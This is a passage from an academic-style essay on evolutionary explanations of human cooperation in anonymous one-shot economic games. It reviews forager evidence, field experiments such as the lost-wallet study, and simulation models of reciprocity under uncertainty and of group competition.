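Fehr and Henrich infer from this that selection should have favoured people who could tell when cooperation would benefit them. The chance of meeting again must have varied with circumstances, and so must the threshold above which cooperating was the better choice. People who cooperated above the threshold and defected below it would have done better than people who always cooperated. Someone who can see that a 0.3 chance of meeting again is too low should have no difficulty seeing that zero is too low. Such a person would defect in an anonymous one-shot game, so the mismatch argument could not explain why many people cooperate in one. Fehr and Henrich add that laboratory players cooperate more when they will meet again.

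This inference assumes that people who respond to a low chance of meeting again will do so however they learn of it. People's ancestors had to judge that chance from signs such as an unfamiliar face, a foreign way of speaking or the distance from home, and a rule that uses these signs may not respond to a written statement that the game will be played once. Price makes the related point that an ancestral encounter would have been more or less anonymous only in a remote place without witnesses, whereas a laboratory is full of other subjects and of experimenters keenly interested in what everyone does. Even players who consciously believe that their choices are secret may have "semi-autonomous" mechanisms that respond to the crowded room.

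The formula also treats the continuation probability as fixed, but outside the laboratory people can often influence it by choosing whom to deal with again. Raihani and Bshary discuss models in which a small favour to a stranger serves as a test. If the stranger responds well, the two may start a lasting relationship, and if not, the helper has lost little. A low chance of meeting again may then be a reason to be kind, because kindness raises that chance.

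### Foragers and strangers

Fehr and Henrich look at recent nomadic foragers to find out how often people's ancestors met strangers. Many lived in bands of about 25 people, but individuals kept moving between bands, and whole bands gathered when water or game was concentrated in one place. A language group usually had several thousand members.

Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, an adult with grown children had about 24 partners in hxaro, a system of lasting trading partnerships. In hard times, a family might walk 200 kilometres to stay with a partner for several weeks. There they shared water and meat with everyone in the camp, although they had no long-term ties with most of these people. During a severe drought in 1952, seven groups came together at a water hole that many of them had not used in living memory. Droughts this severe occurred about twice a century, so the average person would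 live through one.

Fehr and Henrich also estimate how many people a forager could have met. To maintain hxaro partnerships, an average adult had to travel over at least 10,000 square kilometres, an area with more than 1,000 inhabitants. Husbands and wives were born 70 kilometres apart on average, and Fehr and Henrich infer from this that a person looking for a spouse covered an area with about 1,500 people. Both figures correspond to roughly one person per ten square kilometres, so they indicate how many people lived within reach, not how many a forager dealt with or how often.

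The accounts from Australia are more direct. In the Western Desert, people travelled hundreds of miles to get a kind of acacia wood for spears. The life histories of Pintupi people who had grown up as foragers mention frequent encounters with complete strangers. Some of these led to trade or an exchange of news, and others to violence. Aboriginal groups across a vast region had elaborate rituals for bringing strangers peacefully into camp, and usually killed strangers who did not perform them. Fehr and Henrich ask why nearly all these groups would have such rituals if they never met strangers. In North America, the Tlingit of the Alaskan panhandle raided as far south as Puget Sound.

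Most foragers anthropologists have studied live on poor land that farmers did not want. Fehr and Henrich argue that foragers in richer places lived in larger, denser societies and would have had more contact with strangers. They admit their survey lacks rigour, because systematic evidence about the distant past does not exist.

Price thinks that encounters with complete strangers were rare in ancestral times, and that anonymous encounters certain not to be repeated were rarer still. He imagines a man hunting gazelle in a remote place who meets a stranger. To be sure of anonymity, the hunter would have to know that the stranger did not recognize him, would never see him again, and could not describe him to anyone who might. Price remarks that the only thorough way to stop someone from talking about you is to destroy their ability to communicate, for example by killing them. There would also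 be no experimenter to end the encounter, and a stranger who felt cheated could attack on the spot or come back later.

Much of Fehr and Henrich's evidence is compatible with premise 1, which concerns repeated or observed dealings. A !Kung visitor who took too much meat might never again see the people who went short, but the visitor's hxaro partner would hear about it, and that relationship was meant to last for years. A stranger who entered an Australian camp through a ritual did so in front of its residents. The threshold formula leaves out these third parties because it counts only future meetings between the same two players.

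Chance meetings in the desert and long-distance raids come closer to an anonymous one-shot game. They show that people sometimes dealt with strangers far from anyone who knew them, so it is hard to maintain that such situations were wholly new. But it isn't clear that these encounters would have taught people to be generous. In several of these accounts, strangers were dangerous, and people usually responded with caution or violence. If laboratory players were applying a rule for strangers met far from home, we would expect them to keep their money. Their generosity suggests that they treat an anonymous partner more like an acquaintance or a guest whom someone has introduced. A defender of the mismatch argument must then rely more on premise 3 to explain which features of the laboratory produce this response.

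Raihani and Bshary think that ancestral foragers probably did have some one-off encounters with strangers, though they consider it an open question how common these were. They also note that a single meeting can contain many decisions. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment, each player makes one choice before learning what the other chose. Two traders who meet once can exchange their goods a few at a time, watch each other, and stop if one of them holds back. In theoretical models, cooperation can be stable under these conditions even if the traders never meet again. A person could therefore have dealt with many strangers only once and still have had little experience of anything like a laboratory game.

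The payoffs in laboratory games may be unfamiliar too. In the standard public goods game, every dollar contributed adds the same amount to the pot. Raihani and Bshary suggest that in many real group tasks, the first contributions matter much more than later ones. For example, two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift would each prefer that the other dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. In such a task, a selfish person who can't tell what others will do may do best by helping some of the time, even among strangers. If people learned about joint work from tasks like these, they might contribute to a laboratory pot for reasons unrelated to repetition or reputation.

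### Other primates and other societies

Fehr and Henrich also test the mismatch argument by comparing humans with other primates. Many primate species live in small groups like those researchers assume for early humans, where individuals can interact repeatedly and build reputations. Yet unrelated members of these groups cooperate far less than humans do, and researchers have seen nothing close to strong reciprocity among them. Primates in zoos and research centres often live in much larger groups than in the wild, but they don't mistake strangers for partners or relatives. Chimpanzees on patrol attack smaller parties they meet from other groups.

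The zoo evidence is weak. An animal can misapply a rule only if it has the rule, so if other primates never evolved much reciprocity with non-relatives, a larger enclosure won't make them cooperate by mistake. Zoo animals also see each other every day, so their interactions are neither anonymous nor one-shot. But the comparison with other primates reveals a gap in the mismatch argument. If living in small groups and meeting repeatedly were enough to produce generous rules, other primates should have them too. Something else must explain why humans acquired such rules, and Fehr and Henrich reasonably conclude that the mismatch argument is at least incomplete.

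They also ask why people differ so much. In most of the experiments, many players reciprocate while many others act selfishly. If everyone had inherited the same rule from the same past, one might expect them all to make the same mistake. Societies differ too. When the network's anthropologists ran ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25 percent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 percent among the Lamalera of Indonesia, according to Price. A society's exposure to markets and the importance of cooperation with non-relatives in its economy together explained 47 percent of the variation in average offers.

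Such differences would make sense if people learned many of their rules from their society. Alexander (2005), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Strong Reciprocity*, reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the concept itself. To reciprocate, a person must judge that someone has intentionally given them a benefit. To punish a violation, a person must believe that a norm applies. Almost anything can count as a benefit in the right setting, and a norm exists only if enough people share certain beliefs and preferences. Alexander argues that strong reciprocity therefore requires the general ability to form beliefs and attribute them to others, which leaves little for a specialized inherited mechanism to explain. He considers culture at least as important as biology in explaining why people are strong reciprocators.

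If this is right, the shaping distribution is largely the social life a person grew up in, and premise 1 must hold for that life as well as for the distant past.

### Anonymous strangers today

People in modern cities deal with strangers every day. They buy things from them, give up bus seats for them and donate money to people they will never meet. According to the book chapter *Culture-Gene Coevolution*, standard evolutionary approaches fail to explain this kind of cooperation among hundreds or thousands of unrelated people who meet only briefly.

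The lowest offers in the ultimatum game come mostly from societies with less market trade. If experience of strangers taught people to recognize one-shot encounters and act selfishly in them, we would expect the opposite. A defender of the mismatch argument could reply that markets teach people that dealing fairly with strangers is in their own interest, because shops have reputations to protect and customers can complain. Premise 1 would then have to mean that people seldom get the chance to cheat strangers unnoticed, even if they deal with strangers constantly.

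In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) gave people such a chance. Their assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, theatres, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet on the street, asked an employee to take care of it, and left without giving contact details. The wallets were transparent card cases holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45.

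Employees wrote to the owner in 40 percent of cases when the wallet contained no money and in 51 percent when it did. Adding money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the rate rose from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with the larger one. Average rates ranged from 14 to 76 percent across countries.

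Fear of being caught does not seem to explain why money made people more honest, since security cameras and onlookers did not meaningfully change the effect. Employees also did not keep the cash and return the rest; when the researchers collected some of the wallets, more than 98 percent of the money was still there. Concern for the owner played a part. In the same three countries, adding a key, which was useful only to the owner, raised the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money.

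The experiment shows that many people go to some trouble for a stranger outside the laboratory, without knowing that anyone is studying them. But it wasn't fully anonymous, because the employees were at work and the person who had handed in the wallet knew where it was and could come back to ask about it. Scientific American notes that the study does not show what happens to wallets that passers-by find on the street. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, suggests that the apparent honesty of the person who handed in the wallet may have prompted the employee to be honest too. Looking after lost property is also a familiar task at a reception desk, so the employees may have been following a rule in the kind of situation it was made for.

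Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer came closer to an anonymous dictator game with an experiment that *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes. One assistant stood near a bus stop in Las Vegas, busy with a phone call. Another approached a person waiting alone, said they were late for a ride to the airport, and offered the person $20 in casino chips, which the person could share with the stranger on the phone. About two-thirds of laboratory dictators give something, but there was no altruistic giving at the bus stop, according to an outline of the study, *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016).

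One objection is that sharing was harder at the bus stop than in a laboratory. In *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, an online discussion of the study, one participant suggests that people may have been reluctant to start a conversation with a stranger. Another points out that the recipient in a laboratory game has come to take part and has waited like everyone else, whereas the man on the phone just happened to be there. People don't normally share a windfall with whoever is standing nearby. Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, found the opposite in another dictator game, whose subjects did not know they were in an experiment but behaved very pro-socially. People who don't know they are in an experiment are therefore not always selfish, and their behaviour depends heavily on the details of the situation.

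The Las Vegas result is hard to reconcile with the view that people simply like to divide money fairly. It also counts against the idea that people carry a broad rule of sharing with strangers from daily life into the laboratory, since nobody applied such a rule at the bus stop. It fits better with Price's view that something in the laboratory prompts people to be generous.

The economists Steven Levitt and John List argued in 2007 that laboratory games may overstate how generous people are elsewhere, partly because subjects know that researchers are examining what they do. If players give money to look decent to the experimenter, they have correctly noticed that someone is watching, and their generosity is not the generalization error that the mismatch argument proposes. Double-blind procedures only halve giving in dictator games, so this motive may account for a good part of it, but probably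 not all.

The mismatch argument also suggests that people who share more in daily life should give more in the games. Gurven and Winking (2008), in *Collective Action in Action*, tested this among the Tsimane, who live by foraging and small-scale farming in lowland Bolivia. They compared how much people gave in several games with how they shared food, visited others, brewed and drank beer, worked together and contributed to a feast. None of these was robustly correlated with giving in the games. Everyone could still be applying a rule from daily life, but the study found no evidence that a person's own sharing habits determine what they do in a game.

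It is even less clear what punishment corresponds to in everyday life. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory but describes its effectiveness in the field as controversial. Refusing a low offer resembles breaking off negotiations with someone who demands too much, which people often do. Paying to reduce a stranger's earnings has no such obvious counterpart, and anyone who calls it a misapplied rule needs to identify the everyday situations in which people learned to do it.

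## Why a rule shaped under uncertainty cooperates in one-shot games

A person who meets a stranger can misjudge the future in two ways. They can do a favour for someone they never see again, which wastes the favour, or turn away someone they then run into every week for years, which may lose them a valuable partnership. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity …*, imagine a job candidate who refuses to share a taxi at the airport with a man in khakis and discovers the next day that the man chairs the department. The candidate would have lost little by sharing the taxi, even if the man had been nobody in particular.

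Error management theory deals with choices of this kind. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) explain in *The evolution of error* that when people cannot predict outcomes precisely and one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, an effective strategy can lean towards the less harmful mistake. Raihani and Bshary give the example of a meerkat that hears an alarm call. Fleeing from a false alarm uses some energy, while ignoring a real one may get the meerkat killed, so meerkats do well to flee even if many alarms are false.

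Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, asked whether this difference in losses is enough to make people generous in one-shot games. They simulated populations in which agents gain or lose only by interacting in pairs. No groups compete, and nobody outside a pair learns what happened in it, so neither group selection nor reputation can contribute to the result.

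### From a noisy cue to a decision

Each population has 500 agents. In every generation, the program pairs them at random and assigns each pair to a one-shot or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent can give up 1 point to give its partner a larger benefit, between 1.5 and 10 points depending on the run. After each round of a repeated game, there is a fixed probability of another round. This probability ranges from 0.5 to 0.99 across runs, so repeated games last between 2 and 100 rounds on average.

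The agents do not know whether their game is one-shot or repeated. Each sees only a number that stands for all the hints a real person might have, such as a partner's accent or the distance from home. This cue tends to be higher in repeated games, but the two ranges overlap. In the main example, cues have a mean of −1 in one-shot games and +1 in repeated ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both.

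An agent uses the cue to form a belief about the game and then decides what to do. An agent that cooperates plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's last move. An agent that defects does so in every round. Agents then have offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the offspring inherit their parent's rule with occasional small mutations, and the parents die. The cycle runs for 10,000 generations.

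### How likely a repeated game has to be

A simple case shows how much evidence an agent should want that a game is one-shot before defecting. Suppose each player can give up 1 point to give the other 3, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. In a one-shot game, a cooperator earns 3 − 1 = 2 points and a defector earns 3, so cooperating earns 1 point less. In a repeated game with n rounds on average, a cooperator earns 2 points per round, or 2n. A defector earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the partner stops giving. Cooperating therefore earns 2n − 3 points more than defecting.

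If q is the chance that the game is repeated, cooperating pays when

q × (2n − 3) > (1 − q) × 1, or q > 1/(2n − 2).

The threshold is 1/8 if repeated games last five rounds on average, and 1/18 if they last ten. In the ten-round case, even an agent that is 90 percent sure it will never meet its partner again should cooperate.

For a benefit b and a cost c, the threshold is c/((b − c)(n − 1)), which is Fehr and Henrich's condition in another form. In the example, a defector gains 1 point immediately and mutual cooperation adds 2 points per round, so the expected number of further rounds, q(n − 1), must exceed 1/2.

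Such cooperation follows from ordinary reasoning about expected payoffs, although Delton and colleagues call it "irrational", in quotation marks. Similarly, it is sensible to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 20 percent, even if you believe it will probably stay dry.

### What evolved

In the first set of simulations, agents form the most accurate beliefs possible by correctly combining the cue with their knowledge of how common one-shot games are. An agent believes a game is one-shot if it is more likely to be one-shot than repeated. The probability of cooperating given each belief evolves across generations. The first generation almost always defects when it believes a game is one-shot, which is the standard advice.

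In the main examples, the benefit is 3 points and half of all games are one-shot. The table compares the threshold derived above with the behaviour that evolved.

| Chance that a game believed to be one-shot is repeated | Average rounds if repeated | Chance above which cooperating pays | Cooperation that evolved in games believed to be one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 | 12.5% | 87% |
| 16% | 10 | 5.6% | 96% |
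| 7% | 10 | 5.6% | 47% |

In all three cases, the chance that the agent is wrong exceeds the threshold. Delton and colleagues also solved a simplified version of the model mathematically and found that the best response is always all or nothing, so the 47 percent in the last row is not an ideal mixture and probably reflects weak selection. The advantage of cooperating is smallest in this case relative to agents' total earnings, which leaves more room for random mutation to shift the probability.

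In the second set of simulations, agents always cooperate if they believe a game is repeated and always defect if they believe it is one-shot, but the amount of evidence they need to conclude that a game is one-shot can evolve. They begin with a threshold that makes them equally likely to cooperate in a one-shot game and to defect in a repeated one, at 16 percent each in the main example. They end up cooperating in about 60 percent of one-shot games and defecting in 1 percent of repeated ones. Agents that followed the derived thresholds exactly would cooperate in about 49 percent of one-shot games if repeated games lasted five rounds on average, and in about 66 percent if they lasted ten.

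Delton and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of each kind and then repeated them all with agents that accidentally defected 5 percent of the time. They also gave these agents a harsher strategy of never cooperating again with a partner who defected, so a single accident could end a partnership. Agents still evolved to cooperate in one-shot games, although noticeably less when 90 percent of games were one-shot. Cooperation failed to evolve mostly when benefits were small and repeated games were short, conditions under which it usually fails in repeated games too.

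The rarity of one-shot games still matters here, but less than in other versions of the mismatch argument. Their frequency explains about 2 percent of the variation between runs in the first set and about a third in the second. Delton and colleagues think even the lowest share they tried, 10 percent, is about ten times too high for ancestral hunter-gatherers. Readers who accept Fehr and Henrich's evidence about foragers and strangers will doubt that estimate, but the model's result doesn't depend on it, because generosity evolved in many runs with a much larger share of one-shot games.

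The agents in the model's first set judge the chance of a further meeting as well as anyone could, and they still cooperate in most games that they believe are one-shot. This result also counters Fehr and Henrich's argument that people who can judge this chance should defect when it is low. Raihani and Bshary give another reason why the chance is seldom negligible. People tend to stay in the same area, so one meeting with someone makes another more likely.

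### When the chance of repetition is zero

One-shot games make up between 10 and 90 percent of these agents' games in every generation, so they help shape the agents' rule. Even the best available rule wastes some favours, because a rule that wasted fewer would lose more partners.

However, the agents are never certain that a game is one-shot. If the chance of repetition is exactly zero, cooperating loses 1 point no matter how long repeated games last. Delton and colleagues argue that such certainty doesn't exist in real life, where an encounter becomes one-shot only in retrospect, for example when one person dies. An experimenter who keeps the players apart and never lets them learn each other's identity comes very close to creating that certainty.

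Whether the model predicts cooperation in a game that an experimenter guarantees is one-shot depends on how finely the rule distinguishes degrees of belief. In the first set of simulations, an agent that is 99 percent sure a game is one-shot behaves exactly like one that is 55 percent sure. In the second set, an agent defects if it sees a low enough cue. In the main example, a cue of −2 leaves less than a 2 percent chance of repetition, well below both thresholds, so a finer rule would defect. Some of the generosity in the first set therefore arises because the rule treats clear cases like this one the same as the many doubtful ones.

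To explain laboratory generosity, defenders of the model must assume either that people's rules are this coarse or that people give an experimenter's assurance less weight than other evidence. Delton and colleagues suggest that people may weigh the assurance against signs that the other players belong to their own community. They don't choose between the two sets of simulations, and suspect that selection has altered both beliefs and motives.

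The model also explains little about differences between people. When benefits are modest and repeated games last five or ten rounds, nearly all agents in the first set become generous, whereas in many experiments about half of the players give nothing. People may have learned to expect different things from strangers, but the simulations do not show how those differences would arise.

The model also does not cover punishment. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, argue that people punish in order to get better treatment later. They cite studies in which people punish more readily if they intend to cooperate with the offender in future, or if they expect further mistreatment when they let an offence pass. In another simulation, they and their colleagues let agents vary by degrees in their willingness to punish. Some willingness evolved even in groups of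 25, because offenders treated an agent better after that agent had punished them. But those groups lasted, unlike the encounters in one-shot games. To explain punishment in anonymous one-shot games, Krasnow and Delton call such encounters "evolutionarily anomalous", a claim of novelty that their account of generosity does not need.

### Partners who forgive

The agents in the 2011 model can only cooperate from the start or defect forever, and tit-for-tat players answer an opening defection by defecting themselves. An opening defection therefore prevents any later cooperation, which is why an agent that mistakes a repeated game for a one-shot game loses as much as 2n − 3 points. In a letter published later the same year, McNally and Tanner objected that real people are more flexible. A hesitant player might defect at first and begin to cooperate once the interaction continues, and a forgiving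 partner might accept this.

In the earlier example, suppose a player defects in the first round against a tit-for-tat partner and then always cooperates. The player gains 1 point in the first round by withholding a favour. In the second round, the partner retaliates, so the player earns −1 instead of 2. From the third round on, both cooperate. If the game lasts ten rounds on average, a second round follows with probability 0.9, so the player loses an average of 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 points compared with cooperating from the start. If the relationship could not be repaired, the average loss would be 17 points.

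An agent that has this option should cooperate in the first round only if q × 1.7 > 1 − q, which means q, the chance of repetition, must exceed 37 percent. Agents that are wrong about one-shot games 16 percent of the time would do better to defect first and apologize later. If the partner forgave without retaliating, the agent would lose nothing by defecting first, so cooperating in the first round would not be justified however likely repetition was.

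In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton, Krasnow and colleagues agreed that hesitant strategies might reduce the advantage of cooperating first, but maintained that selection would still act in the same direction. The calculation above shows that the direction can reverse. Delton and colleagues also argued that hesitant strategies can't represent human behaviour, because people are generous on the first move. Many people are, but the model was supposed to explain that generosity. If selection favours hesitant agents once they are possible, uncertainty does not explain why people aren't hesitant.

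In 2014, Matthew Zefferman published simulations that tested the objection. Raihani and Bshary report that including repentant and forgiving strategies greatly reduced the advantage of cooperating in apparently one-shot games, and sometimes made cooperating a disadvantage. Zefferman concluded that people must also learn cooperative norms from those around them, as theories of cultural group selection propose.

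In their commentary, Delton and Krasnow point out that two of Zefferman's four versions reproduce their finding. They say that in the other two, which use a carefully chosen mix of strategies, the best first move is to defect even if a player is certain the relationship will last. Someone who mistakes such a relationship for a one-shot encounter then loses nothing by defecting, so their theory also predicts no generosity there. They add that they had assumed reciprocity, as had supporters of cultural group selection, including Fehr and Henrich, and had never tried to explain how it first evolved.

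This is a fair answer for cases in which defecting first is always best, but it leaves out intermediate cases. In the example with the apologetic player, reciprocity is beneficial, and someone who knows the game is repeated gains 1.7 points by cooperating from the start. That gain is too small to justify generosity when the chance of repetition is only 16 percent. Uncertainty about repetition favors generosity toward strangers only if defecting first would lose many points in a repeated game.

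Experiments could settle this point, as Raihani and Bshary suggest. They would need to measure how often people forgive a partner who defects at first and then starts to cooperate. If most people forgive readily, Delton and colleagues' model exaggerates the harm of a bad start. If people give up on such partners, or tell others about them, the model may understate it.

Other theorists reach less favourable conclusions about error management. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) state theirs in their paper's title, *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*.

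### Selfish by default, friendly on reflection

Uncertainty about repetition can also produce people whose first impulse is selfish. In a model by Adam Bear and David Rand, agents can give up some of their payoff to deliberate and find out which kind of game they are in. Selection can favour agents that cooperate by default and deliberate in order to defect in one-shot games, but it never favours agents that defect by default and deliberate in order to cooperate in repeated ones. In *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation*, Jagau and van Veelen (2017) show that this result depends on Bear and Rand's assumption that the amount given up is equally likely to take any value within a certain range.

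If the costs of deliberating cluster around a middle value, as in a bell curve, rather than all being equally likely, selection can also favour agents that defect on impulse and deliberate in order to cooperate when the game is repeated. Nothing suggests that equally likely costs are the more realistic assumption. Someone who is sometimes rushed and sometimes idle, but usually in between, would face costs closer to the bell curve.

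In an earlier seminar summary, Jagau and van Veelen (2016) also described outcomes in which players wait to see whether a game is repeated instead of trying to find out in advance. Waiting, like McNally and Tanner's hesitant strategy, is attractive because a player who can still build a relationship later has less need to invest in it at the first meeting.

Together, these results limit what uncertainty alone can explain. It gives people a reason to be generous when mistakes about lasting relationships do serious harm and are hard to repair, but under other assumptions it favours caution.

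### When people can give a little less

The model of Delton and colleagues assumes that reciprocity evolves when people interact repeatedly. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) dispute this assumption in *Super-additive cooperation*. Ernst Fehr, who co-wrote the paper, had accepted the assumption in the 2003 chapter with Henrich. In their model, agents can give any amount instead of choosing between cooperation and defection, which makes reciprocity much less stable.

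Two players each receive an endowment. The first gives any part of theirs to the second, who receives double that amount. The second then gives any part of their own endowment to the first, who also receives double. A strategy consists of an opening gift and a response function, which determines how much to give for each possible amount of the partner's last gift.

A perfect reciprocator gives back exactly what the partner gave. An escalating player gives more than the partner did whenever possible, so two such players soon give everything. A de-escalating player gives less, so two of them soon give nothing. Ambiguous reciprocity combines the two patterns by raising low amounts and lowering high ones. For example, a player might give 20 percent of the endowment if the partner gave nothing, 50 percent if the partner gave 50, and 80 percent if the partner gave 100. Two players who follow this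 rule settle at 50 percent.

Efferson and colleagues simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 members each, in which partners played each other 100 times. Cooperation evolved and lasted under a wide range of conditions when the simulations excluded ambiguous reciprocity. When they allowed it, cooperative strategies often spread but never lasted. The results changed little if partners played 1,000 times instead of 100, or if gifts quadrupled in value instead of doubling.

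The collapse begins once nearly everyone is an escalating player with a high opening gift. Everyone then gives the maximum all the time, so how a player would respond to a smaller gift makes almost no difference to anyone's payoff. Selection therefore hardly affects that response, and it drifts at random.

Some of the responses that arise in this way are too lenient. Suppose a player gives 30 cents less for every dollar that a partner permanently withholds. Because gifts are doubled, the partner loses only 60 cents for each dollar saved, so withholding is profitable. If the player instead gave 70 cents less, the partner would lose $1.40 for each dollar saved. Players can protect themselves only if they cut their own gifts by more than 50 cents for each dollar withheld. As long as everyone gives the maximum, nobody finds out which players would cut their gifts by that much.

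An ambiguous player, who gives slightly less than the maximum even to a fully generous partner, can exploit this leniency. A small mutation in how an escalating player responds to large gifts is enough to produce one. Once ambiguous players have spread, de-escalating players displace them, and the population ends up giving very little. Because ambiguous players do not last, Efferson and colleagues do not expect to find many in experiments.

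In a prisoner's dilemma with only two moves, players cannot give slightly less, so the 2011 model could not have shown this weakness. Efferson and colleagues note that cooperation in two-move games has a similar problem when strategies can consider more past rounds. They also repeated their simulations with players who make mistakes, because mistakes had stabilized cooperation in some earlier models by exposing differences between strategies. Repeated interaction still did not sustain cooperation in these simulations.

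Their simulations of repeated dealings leave out uncertainty about whether a game will be repeated. They argue that this gives cooperation its best chance, because agents who keep a partner for 100 rounds never mistake that partner for a stranger. Their objection to Delton and colleagues is therefore about whether repeated dealings alone make people cooperate with lasting partners, not about error management itself. If they do not, people have no valuable partnerships to lose by treating a stranger badly.

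### Adding competition between groups

Efferson and colleagues are nearly as critical of group competition. In their simulations with one-shot games and competing groups, cooperation within groups evolved only if few people could move between groups, the richer group was very likely to win a contest, and people moved before playing rather than afterwards. People who moved after playing took the gains from cooperation with them, which left a cooperative group with less to fight with. A successful group could also compete with its own equally cooperative descendants, which cancelled its advantage.

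When repeated dealings within groups and competition between groups occurred together, cooperation often evolved where neither had produced it alone. Their combined effect was super-additive, meaning it exceeded the sum of their separate effects. Repeated dealings make high levels of giving possible, and competition eliminates some of the groups in which giving has begun to collapse. This does not require large differences between groups, which accounted for only about 4 to 7 percent of the variation in strategies.

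The three sets of conditions usually led to the following behaviour.

| Conditions | Towards members of the same group | Towards outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings only | Small opening gift, smaller responses | Small opening gift, smaller responses |
| Group competition only | Small opening gift, smaller responses | Small opening gift, smaller responses |
| Both | Large opening gift, larger responses | Small opening gift, smaller responses |

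Since nobody knows how often ancestral groups fought or how freely people moved between them, the researchers simulated 936 combinations of conditions, with 50 populations for each. The combined mechanism led to high cooperation far more reliably than either mechanism alone, though not always. The result therefore depends less on any one set of assumptions about prehistory, but it still requires that groups competed and that those with more resources tended to win.

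### One game with neighbours and outsiders in Papua New Guinea

To compare these predictions with real behaviour, the team ran an experiment with the Ngenika and the Perepka, two groups of small-scale farmers in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The groups lived about 30 kilometres apart and knew of each other, but nobody remembered any hostilities between them. The state has little influence there, so local norms and group ties regulate most social life. Helen Bernhard, one of the researchers, had lived in the area for 15 years and spoke the local language, Tok Pisin.

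Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for informal work. The game was the same as in the simulations, except that players gave whole kina and played only once. First movers chose how much to send. Before learning this amount, second movers stated how much they would send back for each possible amount from zero to five. The experimenter doubled all transfers and dealt with everyone privately, so players knew nothing about their partner except his or her group. Some played with a member of their own group and others with a member of the other group.

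First movers sent much more to members of their own group than to outsiders, and the odds of sending a higher amount were about six times as great. Second movers were also more generous to their own group, whatever amount the first mover had sent, and they sent back more to partners who had sent more. They tended to return more than the first mover had sent when the partner was from their own group, and less when the partner was an outsider. Only the combination of repeated dealings and group competition reliably predicted this pattern.

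The experiment was fairly small, with 34 to 37 people in each role and type of pairing, but the differences were large. It is less clear how far they support the theory, because they show how people in two societies treat insiders and outsiders now, and a local norm of generosity towards one's own group could produce the same behaviour whatever its evolutionary origin. Supporters of the mismatch argument would also expect more generosity towards insiders, since people are more likely to meet them again. The case against repeated dealings as a sufficient cause therefore rests mainly on the simulations, in which such dealings fail to produce generous insiders.

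Efferson and colleagues still keep part of the mismatch argument. In their combined model, agents always play repeated games with members of their own group, and the strategies that evolve there predict what people do in a one-shot game with an insider. Efferson and colleagues accept that a psychology based on repeated interactions may be necessary to explain such cooperation. Their results are evidence against the conclusion that group competition played no part, but laboratory players may still be applying a rule made for lasting relationships.

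Like cultural group selection, the combined theory still has to explain why players in ordinary laboratory games treat an unknown partner as an insider. Students in a university laboratory may well treat one another as insiders, but the simulations assume that agents can tell insiders and outsiders apart.

### Whether cooperation exists and whether it lasts

Huebner and colleagues (2025) prove that full cooperation can always be a Nash equilibrium in a framework of repeated dealings that covers all social dilemmas and allows for both direct and indirect reciprocity. This is consistent with the simulations of Efferson and colleagues, which also contain a cooperative equilibrium. Such an equilibrium need not last, because strategies that do equally well can drift into the population and make it vulnerable to exploitation later.

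*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) models players who can leave a partner and look for another. It finds that reciprocity and cooperation can evolve together in the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma if repetition is likely enough, but that the freedom to leave makes it harder for partners to discipline each other. In the 2011 model, a defector stays with the same unforgiving partner until the game ends. A defector who can soon find a new partner loses less than 2n − 3 points by ruining a relationship, so repetition has to be more likely before generosity to a stranger is worthwhile.

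## Habits learned in daily life and unlearned in the laboratory

The agents in these simulations inherit their rules, but people also learn from experience. Someone who has learned since childhood that sharing and keeping promises benefit them may still do both in a laboratory game that rewards neither. This version of the mismatch argument does not depend on assumptions about how often foragers met strangers. It is also easier to test, because experience differs between people and societies, and experimenters can add to it.

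### Generous by habit, selfish on reflection

The psychologist David Rand and colleagues developed the best-known version, the social heuristics hypothesis, in papers from 2012 and 2014. A heuristic is a rule of thumb. According to Horowitz and Michalaki, in *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, people develop cooperative intuitions because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life. They apply these intuitions automatically in unfamiliar situations, but if they stop to think, they can choose an act that suits the situation better. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* describes the misapplication of heuristics as central to the hypothesis. Rand and Nowak, in *Human cooperation*, attribute cooperation in anonymous one-shot games to strategies that people learned in settings where partners met again or heard about each other. In Aumann's terms, people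 would be rule-rational when they decide quickly and act-rational when they reflect.

The hypothesis predicts that people who must decide quickly in an anonymous one-shot game will cooperate more than people who have time to think. If even selfish players gain by cooperating, time to think should make little difference, because both habit and calculation lead to cooperation. People who do not benefit from cooperating in daily life should not have the habit.

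### Paying to find out which game it is

Bear and Rand's 2016 model shows how such a combination could evolve or be worth learning. Its agents can give up some payoff to deliberate, which tells them whether a game is one-shot or repeated. An agent that acts on impulse does the same thing in both kinds of game. The amount of payoff an agent must give up to deliberate varies at random from game to game. A strategy specifies what the agent does on impulse, what it does in each kind of game after deliberating, and the most payoff it will give up to deliberate.

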